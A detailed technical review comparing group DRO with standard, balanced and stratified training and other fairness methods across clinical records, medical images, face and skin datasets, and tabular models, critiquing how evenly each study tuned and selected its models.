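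Each run of standard or balanced training stopped according to one of three scores on held-out data: average loss, worst-group loss or worst-group AUC. Worst-group selection was then applied to all the resulting models, regardless of stopping score or sampling method. The study therefore can't separate the effect of worst-group early stopping from that of choosing configurations by worst-group performance.

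The five versions of group DRO take the same gradient step on the weighted loss. After each batch, they update each group's weight using $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta s_g)$, but each version defines the score $s_g$ differently.

| Version | Score $s_g$ that raises the weight |
|---|---|
| Original | $L_g$, the group's average loss |
| Incidence-adjusted | $L_g - H_g$, where $H_g$ depends on how common the outcome is |
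| AUC-based | $1 - \mathrm{AUC}_g$ |
| Favouring small groups | $L_g + C/p_g$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data |
| Favouring large groups | $L_g + C\sqrt{p_g}$ |

### Why a high loss need not mean poor predictions

Suppose a model knows nothing about individual patients and gives everyone in a group the same risk, equal to the group's outcome rate $\pi_g$. Its average loss is the entropy of the outcome:

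$$H_g = -\pi_g \ln \pi_g - (1-\pi_g)\ln(1-\pi_g)$$

This is small when the outcome is rare, because predicting a very low risk for everyone is then nearly always right. The table applies the formula to the Stanford death rates and shows the result next to the AUC of the standard model.

| Age | Died in hospital | Loss from predicting the group's death rate | AUC of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
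| 18–29 | 0.69% | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 0.61% | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 1.79% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 2.51% | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 2.91% | 0.132 | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 4.08% | 0.171 | 0.73 |

The youngest and oldest patients tie for the lowest AUC. But even a useless model has a loss of only 0.041 on the youngest, less than half the standard model's average loss over all patients (0.090). Group DRO in its original form would therefore give the youngest patients little weight, however badly the model ranked them. Pfohl and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher losses, and that these losses had little relation to the groups' AUC or calibration.

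The incidence adjustment subtracts $H_g$, so it measures how much the model improves on a prediction based only on the group's death rate. If a model had a loss of 0.035 on the youngest patients and 0.140 on the oldest, the adjusted scores would be −0.006 and −0.031, and the youngest would count as worse served.

The adjustment can also overcorrect. The youngest group's score can't fall below −0.041 even with a perfect model, whereas cutting the oldest group's loss by a third lowers its score to −0.057. The youngest would then still count as the worst-served group. The estimates are also noisy because the researchers computed each group's outcome rate from only the current batch. A balanced batch of 512 has about 85 patients from each age band, and more than half of such batches would contain no deaths in the youngest band.

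The AUC-based version does not depend on outcome rates, but it is a heuristic. Raising a group's weight makes training reduce that group's loss, which does not necessarily improve its AUC. The groups' weights can also keep diverging if a gap in AUC persists. With AUCs of 0.73 and 0.89 and a step size of 0.1, the ratio between two groups' weights grows about fivefold every 100 batches.

### What happened to each group

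When predicting deaths in the Stanford data, standard training gave an overall AUC of 0.827 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.83). The table lists the improvements in AUC and calibration that Pfohl and colleagues reported in detail. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual death rate at that risk, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Method | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
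|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group AUC selection, by age | overall AUC | +0.0067 | 0.0012 to 0.016 |
| Worst-group AUC selection, by race | overall AUC | +0.0072 | 0.0013 to 0.016 |
| Worst-group AUC selection, by race | AUC, "Other" race or ethnicity | +0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.027 |
| Worst-group AUC selection, by sex | AUC, women | +0.0070 | 0.0002 to 0.015 |
| Balanced training | calibration error, Black patients | −0.0035 | −0.0089 to −0.0005 |
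| Stratified training | calibration error, ages 18–29 | −0.0030 | −0.0052 to −0.0006 |
| Stratified training | calibration error, ages 30–44 | −0.0027 | −0.0044 to −0.0016 |
| Group DRO | calibration error, ages 75–89 | −0.0037 | −0.0057 to −0.0005 |

Selecting by worst-group AUC also raised overall AUC by 0.0067 when the groups were men and women. Pfohl and colleagues give an interval of 0.0083 to 0.014, which must be a misprint because it excludes the estimate.

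None of these AUC gains went to the worst-served group. Women already had a higher AUC than men (0.85 against 0.78), and patients in the "Other" category already had an AUC of 0.84, level with the best group. Worst-group AUC did not improve under any of the three groupings. Selecting by AUC also raised overall calibration error, which is unsurprising because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, not on whether its predicted risks are accurate.

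Part of the overall gain may be unrelated to groups. The baseline was selected by loss and the alternative by AUC, which gave the alternative an advantage on AUC. The alternative was also selected from more models.

On this task, group DRO's only improvement was a small calibration gain among the oldest patients. With age groups, it did some harm by raising loss and calibration error and lowering AUC, mainly for younger patients. The incidence-adjusted version did the least harm. The AUC-based version did the most, possibly because large, persistent AUC gaps between age groups drive the weights to extremes faster.

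Results on the other four tasks were no better. Stratified training and some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration for long stays, but not the loss. No method beat standard training for readmission. In both intensive-care databases, standard training was generally the best overall and for every group.

### Did group DRO get a fair search?

Pfohl and colleagues searched 16 network configurations for standard training, combining two learning rates, two network depths, two layer sizes and two dropout rates. They searched the same 16 separately for each group in stratified training, with logistic regression as a further option. They trained group DRO with the learning rate, network size and dropout rate that had given standard training the lowest average loss, and searched only the step size for the weights, the size adjustment $C$, balanced or ordinary sampling, and the stopping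 rule.

The published ranges give these totals for the Stanford tasks:

| Method | Network configurations | Candidates in all |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, selected by average loss | 16 | 16 |
| Standard or balanced training, worst-group selection | 16 | 96 |
| Stratified training, each group | 16, plus logistic regression | more than 16 |
| Group DRO, all five versions | 1 | 162 |

Group DRO had the most candidate models, but all of them were variations on a single network tuned for another method. The search did not include weight decay for any of the neural networks, although strong weight decay was one of the two settings in which Sagawa and colleagues found large gains. The other setting, early stopping, was available to every method.

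Some of the 162 candidates were probably wasted. Black patients make up 3.9% of the Stanford data and white patients 53%. In the version favouring small groups, even the smallest value of $C$, 0.01, adds 0.26 to Black patients' score and 0.02 to white patients'. The difference is more than twice the average loss, so nearly all the weight would tend to move to Black patients, however well the model served them.

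This design undermines the study's conclusion that balanced training, stratified training and worst-group selection typically do better than group DRO, because a full hyperparameter search for group DRO might have closed the gap. The design doesn't affect the finding that balanced and stratified training rarely beat standard training, since both methods had their own full search.

The stratified results also limit how much group DRO could have gained from a better search. The 111,452 White patients had the lowest AUC of the five racial and ethnic groups, at 0.80, but a model trained and tuned for them alone did no better than the pooled model. Group DRO would have had to outperform that dedicated model to help them. The same argument applies to the 91,455 men, but it is weaker for small groups, because their separate models have too little data to show how well a model could perform for them.

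Pfohl and colleagues list other limitations. They mostly tested high-capacity models on large data sets, so group DRO might still help with simpler models, smaller cohorts or more extreme imbalance. Grouping patients by one attribute can hide poor results for groups defined by several, such as older Black women. The study also had little power to detect changes in small groups. For instance, the Stanford test set would contain only about 43 deaths among patients aged 18 to 29, and the interval for that group's AUC runs from 0.64 to 0.80.

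### Chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues, who include several researchers from the hospital-records study, tested similar methods on 376,206 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 222,792 from CheXpert. Their models looked for fractures, for collapsed lungs and for "No Finding", meaning no sign of any disease. The abstract counts nine methods, though the full list has ten:

- standard, balanced and stratified training
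- four parity methods, which push the groups' true and false positive rates together
- group DRO
- two methods that raise the weight of difficult examples without group labels: Just Train Twice and adversarially reweighted learning (ARL)

Every run used worst-group AUC to stop training and to choose the configuration. On "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, no method significantly beat balanced training on any measure, and the paper describes the results on the other tasks as similar. Just Train Twice and ARL tended to perform worse and be less well calibrated. Balanced training sometimes beat standard and stratified training, especially on AUC, so group labels were of some use here.

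The search was small and uneven:

| Method | Configurations listed |
|---|---|
| Standard, balanced and stratified training; ARL | 1 each |
| Group DRO; FairALM (a parity method) | 3 each |
| Just Train Twice | 6 |
| Adversarial training (a parity method) | 10 |
| MMDMatch and MeanMatch (parity methods) | 13 each |

All the methods shared one learning rate and one batch size. Balanced training was competitive with a single configuration, so its result can't be due to a larger search. The evidence against group DRO is weaker, because only three step sizes were tried, with no listed search over weight decay or the size adjustment. On the other hand, training stopped after 1,000 steps without improvement, about a quarter of a pass through MIMIC-CXR, so runs could be very short, and group weights have the most influence early in training. In MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues tried 20 configurations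 of group DRO on medical images, and it also did no better than standard training.

Parity methods closed the gaps only by making the model worse. Three of them have an adjustable penalty, and with the penalty at zero they are identical to balanced training. As the penalty grew, the groups' error rates converged, but no group improved on any of the performance measures. The models predicted "No Finding", so recall here is the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears, and specificity is the share of patients with disease whom it correctly flags. When recall rose for a group, specificity fell. Penalties strong enough to equalise the error rates sharply reduced AUC and made calibration much worse. Selecting by worst-group AUC therefore favoured weak penalties, which left the original gaps largely in place.

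Later work shows that this outcome can be avoided. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* combined balanced sampling with adversarial training for pneumonia detection. Overall performance held up and the excess of false positives among women shrank, but the gap in sensitivity between men and women widened. When each method was tested alone, adversarial training reduced the AUC gap to 0.003, compared with 0.027 for balanced sampling.

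### When the labels are wrong

A rule-based program extracted the labels for these X-rays from radiologists' written reports rather than from the images. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that the program had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and three racial or ethnic categories. Only 64.1% of those reports actually indicated no finding.

The label error rate differed significantly by age, but not by sex or by race and ethnicity. It was highest for patients over 80 and lowest for those aged 18 to 40, and the models' AUC was lowest in the oldest patients. Part of the age difference may arise because healthy X-rays are rarer among older people, so the same rate of mistakes on unhealthy X-rays produces a larger share of wrong "No Finding" labels.

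Wrong labels in the test set place a ceiling on the score that a good model can get. Suppose a share $a$ of the patients labelled positive really are positive, and a share $b$ of those labelled negative are too. If mislabelled patients get the same range of scores as others with the same true condition, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a-b)\,(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

This is because a pair with both labels right is scored correctly, a pair with both labels wrong is scored in reverse, and a pair with the same true condition has a 50% chance of being scored as correct. With $a = 0.641$ and no errors among the negatives, a perfect model would have a measured AUC of 0.82. If 75% of the positive labels were right for younger patients and 50% for older ones, again with no errors among the negatives, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 in both groups would have measured AUCs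 of 0.80 and 0.70.

The assumption about scores is strong, because a model may learn to copy the labelling program's mistakes and so score better than the formula predicts. Still, label errors can make a group look badly served when it isn't. Group DRO would then raise that group's weight and train harder on its wrong labels. Worst-group selection has the same weakness because it uses the same labels for validation.

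Zhang and colleagues also compared predictions with outcomes that hospitals record more reliably. At the same predicted probability of "No Finding", patients in the "Other" racial and ethnic category were more likely to die in hospital than other patients. The models looked equally well calibrated across groups against the original labels, so those labels may have hidden a real difference.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), by contrast, infers that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps in CheXpert, because it found that radiologists' uncertainty did not fall disproportionately on any group. The two results are compatible, since a label can be wrong without having been marked uncertain, and "No Finding" has no uncertain category.

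Label errors that affect only one group are harder to detect. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied breast density on mammograms with 30% of cases mislabelled in one direction. The effect on fairness depended on the size of the group and on how easily a model could tell the groups apart. The authors warn that errors in validation labels matter particularly when developers use those labels to set a decision threshold.

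### A gain in prostate cancer survival

Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) report the clearest favourable result for group DRO in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*. They predicted how long 418,968 American men would survive after surgery to remove the prostate. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk dies sooner. The version below compares patients in one group with patients outside it.

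| | Standard training | Parity penalty | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| Asian patients | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

The score for White patients started at 0.699 and fell very little. Two features of the method may have helped. The loss averages over deaths rather than patients, so a low death rate doesn't by itself make a group's loss small. The researchers also added the whole cohort as an extra group, which stops training from sacrificing overall accuracy.

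But this evidence can't show that group DRO beats a well-tuned alternative. All three models used one fixed learning rate, weight decay and network, and there was no balanced training for comparison. The paper describes an 80/20 split into training and validation data, so the patients who determined when training stopped may also have supplied the scores. A cross-group score can also rise because the model shifts the predicted risk of a whole group up or down, without getting any better at telling its members apart. (Such a shift is useful if the model had misjudged the group's overall risk.)

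Other recent comparisons are closer to the earlier findings. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tested six strategies on 15 X-ray findings. The strategies did not differ significantly in the spread of AUC between groups (p = 0.32), and the unmodified data and balanced sampling were among the best for worst-group AUC. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) included group DRO with ten-year age bands as one of several baselines on chest X-rays, and most of those baselines lost a good deal of AUC as the age shift in the data increased.

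Uneven tuning also persists. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) trained group DRO and every other method with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but tuned its own method's penalties on validation data. A win for the new method would therefore be weak evidence that it outperforms a well-tuned group DRO.

### Are age, sex and race the right groups?

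A gap in a model's performance between men and women may have a cause other than sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which an X-ray model performed better for one sex and balancing the data by sex did not help. Later research found that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were more common in one sex. The gap disappeared once the test data were balanced for these objects.

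Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with CheXpert images, using pacemakers as the misleading cue for fluid around the lungs. In the training data, the cue agreed with the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. Reweighting by sex keeps the overall agreement between 80% and 95%, but in the test data it was 50%. Group DRO over the sexes therefore can't remove the association between cue and diagnosis, however well a developer tunes it, but group DRO over combinations of pacemaker status and diagnosis can.

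They repeated the experiment on three other data sets, with another attribute instead of sex. The table shows the results of group DRO and balanced sampling, averaged over all four data sets.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served group |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% |
| The attribute with the visible gap, such as sex | 69.4% |
| Cue and label | 77.9% |
| Cue, label and that attribute | 79.2% |

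Training on groups not defined by sex alone helped the worse-served sex most. This could plausibly explain some of the disappointing clinical results, though the researchers built the misleading cue into the data and used the same hyperparameters throughout. To use this approach, a hospital would first have to find out what was misleading its model and have labels for it.

Groups can also be too broad. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) reports how well an adapted model predicted deaths in intensive care when patients were divided by ethnicity, sex and insurance together. The model identified 80.5% of the deaths among Black patients, including 94.4% among Black women insured through Medicare but 40.0% among Black women in the "Other" insurance category. The 40.0% figure is based on five deaths, two of which the model identified, and its 95% interval runs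 from about 12% to 77%. The median number of deaths across the 30 combinations was five, so most such estimates are too uncertain to use for training or selecting a model.

Their results also show that a model with a good AUC can fail in practice. Simple reweighting had good AUC and accuracy and almost no false alarms, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only about 15% to 45% of deaths in the ethnic groups, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods. A lower threshold might catch many of the missed deaths, since the model ranked patients well, but the need to lower it can't be seen from the AUC alone.

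Group DRO does not protect a group that the developer leaves out. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that optimising for the known groups either fails to improve on standard training for some omitted group or allows a solution that serves it worse. Defining groups by combinations of attributes can help when there are enough patients. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, this approach cut calibration error within groups by 22.3% and missed admissions by 11.3% in one hospital data set, with no change in AUC. That study did not use group DRO and excluded combinations making up less than 0.1% of patients.

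### Would more data work better?

Pfohl and colleagues concluded that helping a poorly served group may require data from more of its patients, or new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the first suggestion on intensive-care records from 12 hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another.

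The effect varied widely between groups. At one hospital, data from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. Sometimes a group did worse even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Neither increasing a group's share of the data nor choosing hospitals with similar patients reliably improved its accuracy. (Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of this variation is noise.)

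A better predictor of a group's accuracy was whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in that group. Tan, Shen and Chen got the best results by adding data and then recalibrating the predicted risks. Another option is to run a small trial before collecting much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* starts with X-rays from 512 Black and 512 white patients, measures how hard each diagnosis is to learn for each group, and uses those measurements to decide whether to collect further X-rays equally from both groups or to concentrate on one.

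## Does group DRO beat a well-tuned baseline on faces, skin images and tables?

Group DRO has no reliable advantage on faces and skin images. In a 2026 benchmark that ran a long hyperparameter search for every method, it did worse than standard training for the worse-off group on five of seven data sets, mostly by less than a point. On tables, the result depends on how a study defines its groups. When the groups were purely demographic, tree ensembles did as well as group DRO or better. When the groups also depended on the label, group DRO did much better than standard training, but so did a simpler method that balanced the groups.

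### What NH-Fair compared

NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues' benchmark of image models, aims for "fairness without harm", meaning fairer results that leave no group worse off. It compares standard training with 13 alternatives, including group DRO, balanced training by resampling, and data augmentation. Every method started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

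The researchers ran a new search of 100 to 200 configurations for each method on each data set. They used Bayesian search, which picks the next configuration based on earlier results, to set the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into training steps) and the method's own hyperparameters. The project took more than 10,000 hours on A100 chips.

The table gives the lower of two groups' scores, averaged over five runs. The skin-image scores are AUCs, scaled so that a perfect model gets 100, and the rest are accuracies in per cent. Brackets show the standard deviation for standard training.

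| Data set and task | Groups | Standard training | Group DRO | Balanced training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair | gender | 83.76 (0.23) | 83.50 | 83.44 | **83.89** |
| UTKFace: gender | white, non-white | 91.78 (0.61) | 91.41 | 91.60 | **92.19** |
| FairFace: seven ethnic categories | gender | 66.34 (0.37) | 65.22 | 64.51 | **67.69** |
| Facet: whether a face is visible | gender | 64.25 (0.97) | 64.07 | 64.13 | **64.94** |
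| HAM10000: malignant skin lesion | younger, older | 84.67 (2.02) | 83.98 | **84.77** | 84.67 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: malignant skin condition | lighter, darker skin | 88.39 (1.05) | 90.06 | 88.99 | **90.15** |
| Waterbirds: type of bird | land, water background | 84.20 (0.94) | 84.45 | **84.85** | 84.52 |

Standard training beats group DRO on five data sets, but the gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs only on FairFace. Group DRO's only sizeable lead is 1.67 points, on Fitzpatrick17k. Its average over the seven data sets is 80.4, compared with 80.5 for standard training and 80.3 for balanced training, so adjusting the group weights during training made almost no difference overall.

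NH-Fair's search was long, but it tried weight decay only up to 0.01, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had obtained their large gains with 0.1 and 1.0. Runs also stopped when overall validation performance stopped improving, rather than when the worst group's did. NH-Fair therefore shows that group DRO doesn't help within an ordinary range of settings, but it provides weaker evidence about how well the method performs at its best.

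Tan and colleagues also ranked the methods across data sets, using the same statistical test as MEDFAIR, and found that most fairness methods were not significantly better than standard training. With 13 methods and only seven data sets, two mean ranks had to differ by about 6.9 places to count as significant, so the test would miss almost any real improvement.

### Better for both groups, or worse for both?

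NH-Fair compares each model with the chosen standard model on both groups, because a worst-group score doesn't show what happened to the other group. This comparison gives four zones. For each alternative method, the researchers looked for a validation result in the best zone, then the second, then the third. The last two columns count the data sets on which group DRO's selected models fell into each zone.

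| Zone | Compared with standard training | Model selected within the zone | Validation data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | better for both groups | smallest gap | 2 | 1 |
| Sub-optimal | better for the worse-served group, worse for the other | smallest gap | 3 | 1 |
| Degradation | worse for both groups | closest to the standard model | 2 | 5 |
| Unwanted | worse for the worse-served group, better for the other | none | 0 | 0 |

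The average scores are consistent with the test counts. Both groups gained on Fitzpatrick17k, while on Waterbirds one gained and the other lost. Both groups lost on CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and Facet. The fifth loss must be HAM10000, which is borderline because the lower of the two AUCs fell by 0.7 points on average while the higher rose by 0.2.

On four data sets, group DRO's model stayed in the same zone from validation to test. The other three models were worse for both groups on the test data, although on the validation data one had looked better for both groups and two had looked better for one group and worse for the other.

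Selection noise probably explains much of this. Facet's validation set has about 700 women, so a measured accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, ten times the final difference between group DRO and standard training. Among 100 or more configurations, a few are likely to beat the baseline by luck. The researchers chose the baseline on the same validation data, so its score benefited from luck too, but this offsets only part of the error.

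Other methods dropped further between validation and testing. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits a network's last layer, was better for both groups on all seven data sets in validation but on only two in testing. Data augmentation was the only method to stay in the best zone on all seven.

### How much did the selection rules matter?

Tan and colleagues used group labels to select even the "ordinary" baseline, which affects the comparison. They chose it by DTO, the distance from the best score seen for each group. This helped very little compared with choosing by overall performance, raising the worst-group AUC by 1.1 points on HAM10000 and changing the other six scores by 0.1 points or less.

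The second feature is that the zone rule was used to select models for every other method, and this rule can reject the model with the best worst-group score. Suppose standard training scores 84 and 88 on the two groups, one group DRO model scores 87 and 91, and another scores 84.5 and 88.2. Both group DRO models beat standard training on both groups, but the rule picks the second because the gap between its scores is 3.7 points rather than 4. Worst-group selection would pick the first, which scores higher on both groups.

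When both methods were selected by the same rule, overall validation performance, group DRO led on four of the seven data sets and was 0.2 points ahead on average.

| Worst-group score | Standard, own rule | Group DRO, own rule | Standard, overall score | Group DRO, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76 | 83.50 | 83.69 | 83.51 |
| UTKFace | 91.78 | 91.41 | 91.68 | 91.43 |
| FairFace | 66.34 | 65.22 | 66.34 | 65.03 |
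| Facet | 64.25 | 64.07 | 64.16 | 64.19 |
| HAM10000 | 84.67 | 83.98 | 83.61 | 85.23 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 88.39 | 90.06 | 88.46 | 89.66 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20 | 84.45 | 84.20 | 84.76 |

Standard training's five-to-two lead is therefore partly due to the selection rules. Group DRO's four-to-three lead is no more convincing than the first, because most of the change comes from HAM10000, where results also varied most between runs. Neither comparison uses worst-group selection for both methods, which would be the natural test for anyone who cares most about the worst-served group.

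### Which training choices moved the worst group?

Tan and colleagues varied the settings of standard training one at a time. They tried four optimisers (SGD, Adam, AdamW and Adagrad), six batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 and four network depths from 18 to 101 layers. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst options on the worse-served group's score. The weight-decay column compares a tuned penalty with none.

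| | Optimiser | Batch size | Depth | Weight decay | Group DRO against standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| FairFace | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Facet | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| HAM10000 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Waterbirds | 3.4 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

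On every data set, changing the optimiser affected the worst group's score more than switching from standard training to group DRO did. No optimiser was best everywhere, so the researchers warn against using only one for a whole comparison. SGD was the best of the four on CelebA, Facet and HAM10000, while AdamW or Adagrad was best on FairFace, Fitzpatrick17k and Waterbirds.

The main search covered only SGD and Adam. Standard training with AdamW reached 90.45 on Fitzpatrick17k and 86.25 on Waterbirds, above group DRO's scores on the only two data sets where it had won. (Group DRO might have improved with AdamW too, but the researchers did not try it.)

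Starting from a pretrained network raised overall performance, especially on small data sets such as Fitzpatrick17k and Waterbirds. It also helped the worse-served group, but didn't consistently narrow the gap between groups. When the tuning budget is limited, the researchers recommend tuning the optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained network before batch size, weight decay or depth.

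That advice fits the face images better than the others. Batch size had the largest effect on Fitzpatrick17k and Waterbirds, where worst-group scores fell sharply at 1,024 images per step. The learning rate may explain part of this drop, since larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch. Weight decay may look unimportant because the search covered only mild penalties.

### Data augmentation as a rival

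The best-performing alternative in NH-Fair is RandAugment, which uses no group labels and was not designed for fairness. It randomly changes the training images, for example by rotating or shifting them, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. The researchers left out colour changes because skin type was one of the attributes they studied.

RandAugment had a higher worst-group score than standard training on six data sets and tied with it on HAM10000, with an average gain of 0.7 points. It scored higher than group DRO on all seven, though by less than 0.1 points on Fitzpatrick17k and Waterbirds. It added about 2% to computing time.

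Zietlow and colleagues' argument for adding noise probably applies here too. Augmentation makes the training images harder to memorise, whereas group DRO has little training error left to redistribute.

Augmentation is a clearer success by the minimax standard than by parity. The accuracy or AUC gap between the groups widened slightly on five of the seven data sets because the better-served group gained more. A developer could use augmentation and group DRO together, since they change different parts of the training process, but NH-Fair did not test the combination.

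### Is Waterbirds a fairness test?

Tan and colleagues included Waterbirds because earlier fairness papers had used it, but they warn against relying on it. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but not on data about people. DFR, for example, beat standard training by 4.9 points for the worse-served background on Waterbirds. On the other six data sets, it trailed by 1.2 points on average, and by 3.9 on FairFace. Success on Waterbirds may show only that a method can break a link between bird and background, which could be easier than closing a gap between groups of people.

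NH-Fair's way of scoring Waterbirds also hides most of the problem. It groups images only by background, land or water, whereas most earlier work used the four combinations of bird and background. About 78% of the test images on each background show landbirds. A model that correctly classifies 98% of landbirds on land but only 50% of waterbirds on land would therefore have 87% accuracy on land, which would hardly show its failure on waterbirds.

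On Waterbirds in NH-Fair, standard training's accuracy differed by only 2.9 points between the two backgrounds overall, but by an average of 33 points within each type of bird. Group DRO left the 33-point gap almost unchanged, as one would expect if its groups were the two backgrounds alone, while DFR cut it to about 2 points. NH-Fair's worst-group scores of 84% are therefore not comparable with the Waterbirds scores in earlier benchmarks.

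### Vision-language models without training

Models trained on huge collections of images and text can attempt the same tasks without being trained on these data sets. Tan and colleagues asked such models, for example, whether the person in a photograph has wavy hair. They used openly available models, the newest from 2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

Large vision-language models were not consistently fairer than a small trained network. Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, reached 91.3% on the worse background in Waterbirds and 95.8% on the worse-served group in UTKFace, both far above standard training. On CelebA, where the task was to identify wavy hair, it reached only 66.0%, compared with 83.8% for the trained network. Whether hair counts as wavy is a matter of judgement, and a model that wasn't trained on the labels can't learn how the annotators decided.

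Going from 7 to 34 billion parameters in the LLaVA family raised average accuracy by 2.6 points but also widened the average gap between groups from 3.9 to 7.3 points. The wording of the question could matter as much as model size. Rephrasing the question changed one Gemma model's gap on CelebA from 1.8 to 23.6 points.

### Tree ensembles on demographic groups

Group DRO needs a model that can be trained in small gradient steps, such as a neural network. But tree ensembles have long been among the strongest models on tables of data. They combine many decision trees, each a sequence of simple questions such as whether a person is over 40. XGBoost, a popular version, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

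*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) tested whether the choice of model matters more than the training objective. The study compared 17 kinds of model on eight data sets, using more than 340,000 configurations. The data sets ranged from 1,000 loan applicants to 499,350 people in US census data. The study split each data set into four groups by two attributes, usually race and sex, without using the label.

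Gardner and colleagues found that tree ensembles matched or beat the robust and fairness methods in worst-group accuracy on nearly every data set, although the ensembles minimised only average loss. They name two exceptions: a DRO variant that discounts outliers did best on Adult, a set of census records, and a method that trains under a fairness constraint did best on data about crime in US communities. On three of the four largest data sets, XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO both overall and for the worst group.

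A short search can't explain group DRO's defeat. The researchers combined every setting of its neural network with every setting of group DRO itself, and widened a range when one of the best models lay at its edge. If anything, such a full grid favours the methods with more hyperparameters. (The smallest data sets are weak evidence, since the best of thousands of configurations on 1,000 people owes a good deal to luck.)

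Trees were also easier to tune, because their results depended less on the exact configuration, even after the researchers set aside settings that did badly on every data set. They needed far fewer resources to train, and their worst-group accuracy stayed high whichever validation measure the researchers used to select the model. Robust and fairness methods, by contrast, could do well on the measure they were built for and badly on another.

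These results show that a developer who switches from trees to a neural network in order to use group DRO may lose more performance than group DRO recovers. Tree software generally accepts weights on examples, so developers can use balanced training without switching. The results don't show that standard training is a better objective than group DRO.

### Group DRO for tabular foundation models

Since that comparison, pretrained neural networks have become strong competitors to trees. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN learns from a large number of other tables, many of them artificial. A developer then supplies the labelled training table as context, and the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

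Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, adapted TabPFN with group DRO. At its last stage, TabPFN predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled rows. If the vector $u$ represents the new row and $k_i$ represents labelled row $i$, the weight of that row's vote is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp\big(k_i^\top (u \odot s(u))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(k_j^\top (u \odot s(u))\big)}$$

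where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The predicted probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label. A small network $s$ stretches or shrinks each entry of $u$, which changes the rows that count as similar. The method trains only this network, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model.

The method doesn't need group labels. It splits the training rows of each class into clusters according to TabPFN's internal representation, then applies group DRO to the clusters. It also uses the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, with $C = 5$.

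In a simulation, two groups each made up 45% of the training data and two others made up 5% each. Before adaptation, a median of only 23% of the votes on the label of a new row from a small group came from rows in its own group, so the label depended largely on other groups. After adaptation, the median was 56%.

On real data, Kim and colleagues defined each test group by both an attribute and the label, such as women with high incomes. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the attributes, for five data sets covering income, credit, marketing calls, online shopping and taxi rides, and for census data on income within three US states.

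| Method | True group labels | How the authors chose settings or stopped training | Five data sets | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | no | fixed settings, validation accuracy | 44.7% | 63.7% |
| XGBoost | no | validation loss | 46.0% | 66.1% |
| TabPFN | no | no tuning | 47.9% | 66.8% |
| TabPFN, all parameters fine-tuned | no | standard fine-tuning settings | 48.0% | 67.5% |
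| TabPFN with group DRO on clusters | no | worst cluster | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| TabPFN with group DRO on true groups | yes | worst group | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Neural network with group DRO | yes | worst group | 71.8% | 78.0% |
| TabICL with a balanced context | yes | no tuning | 72.0% | 76.1% |

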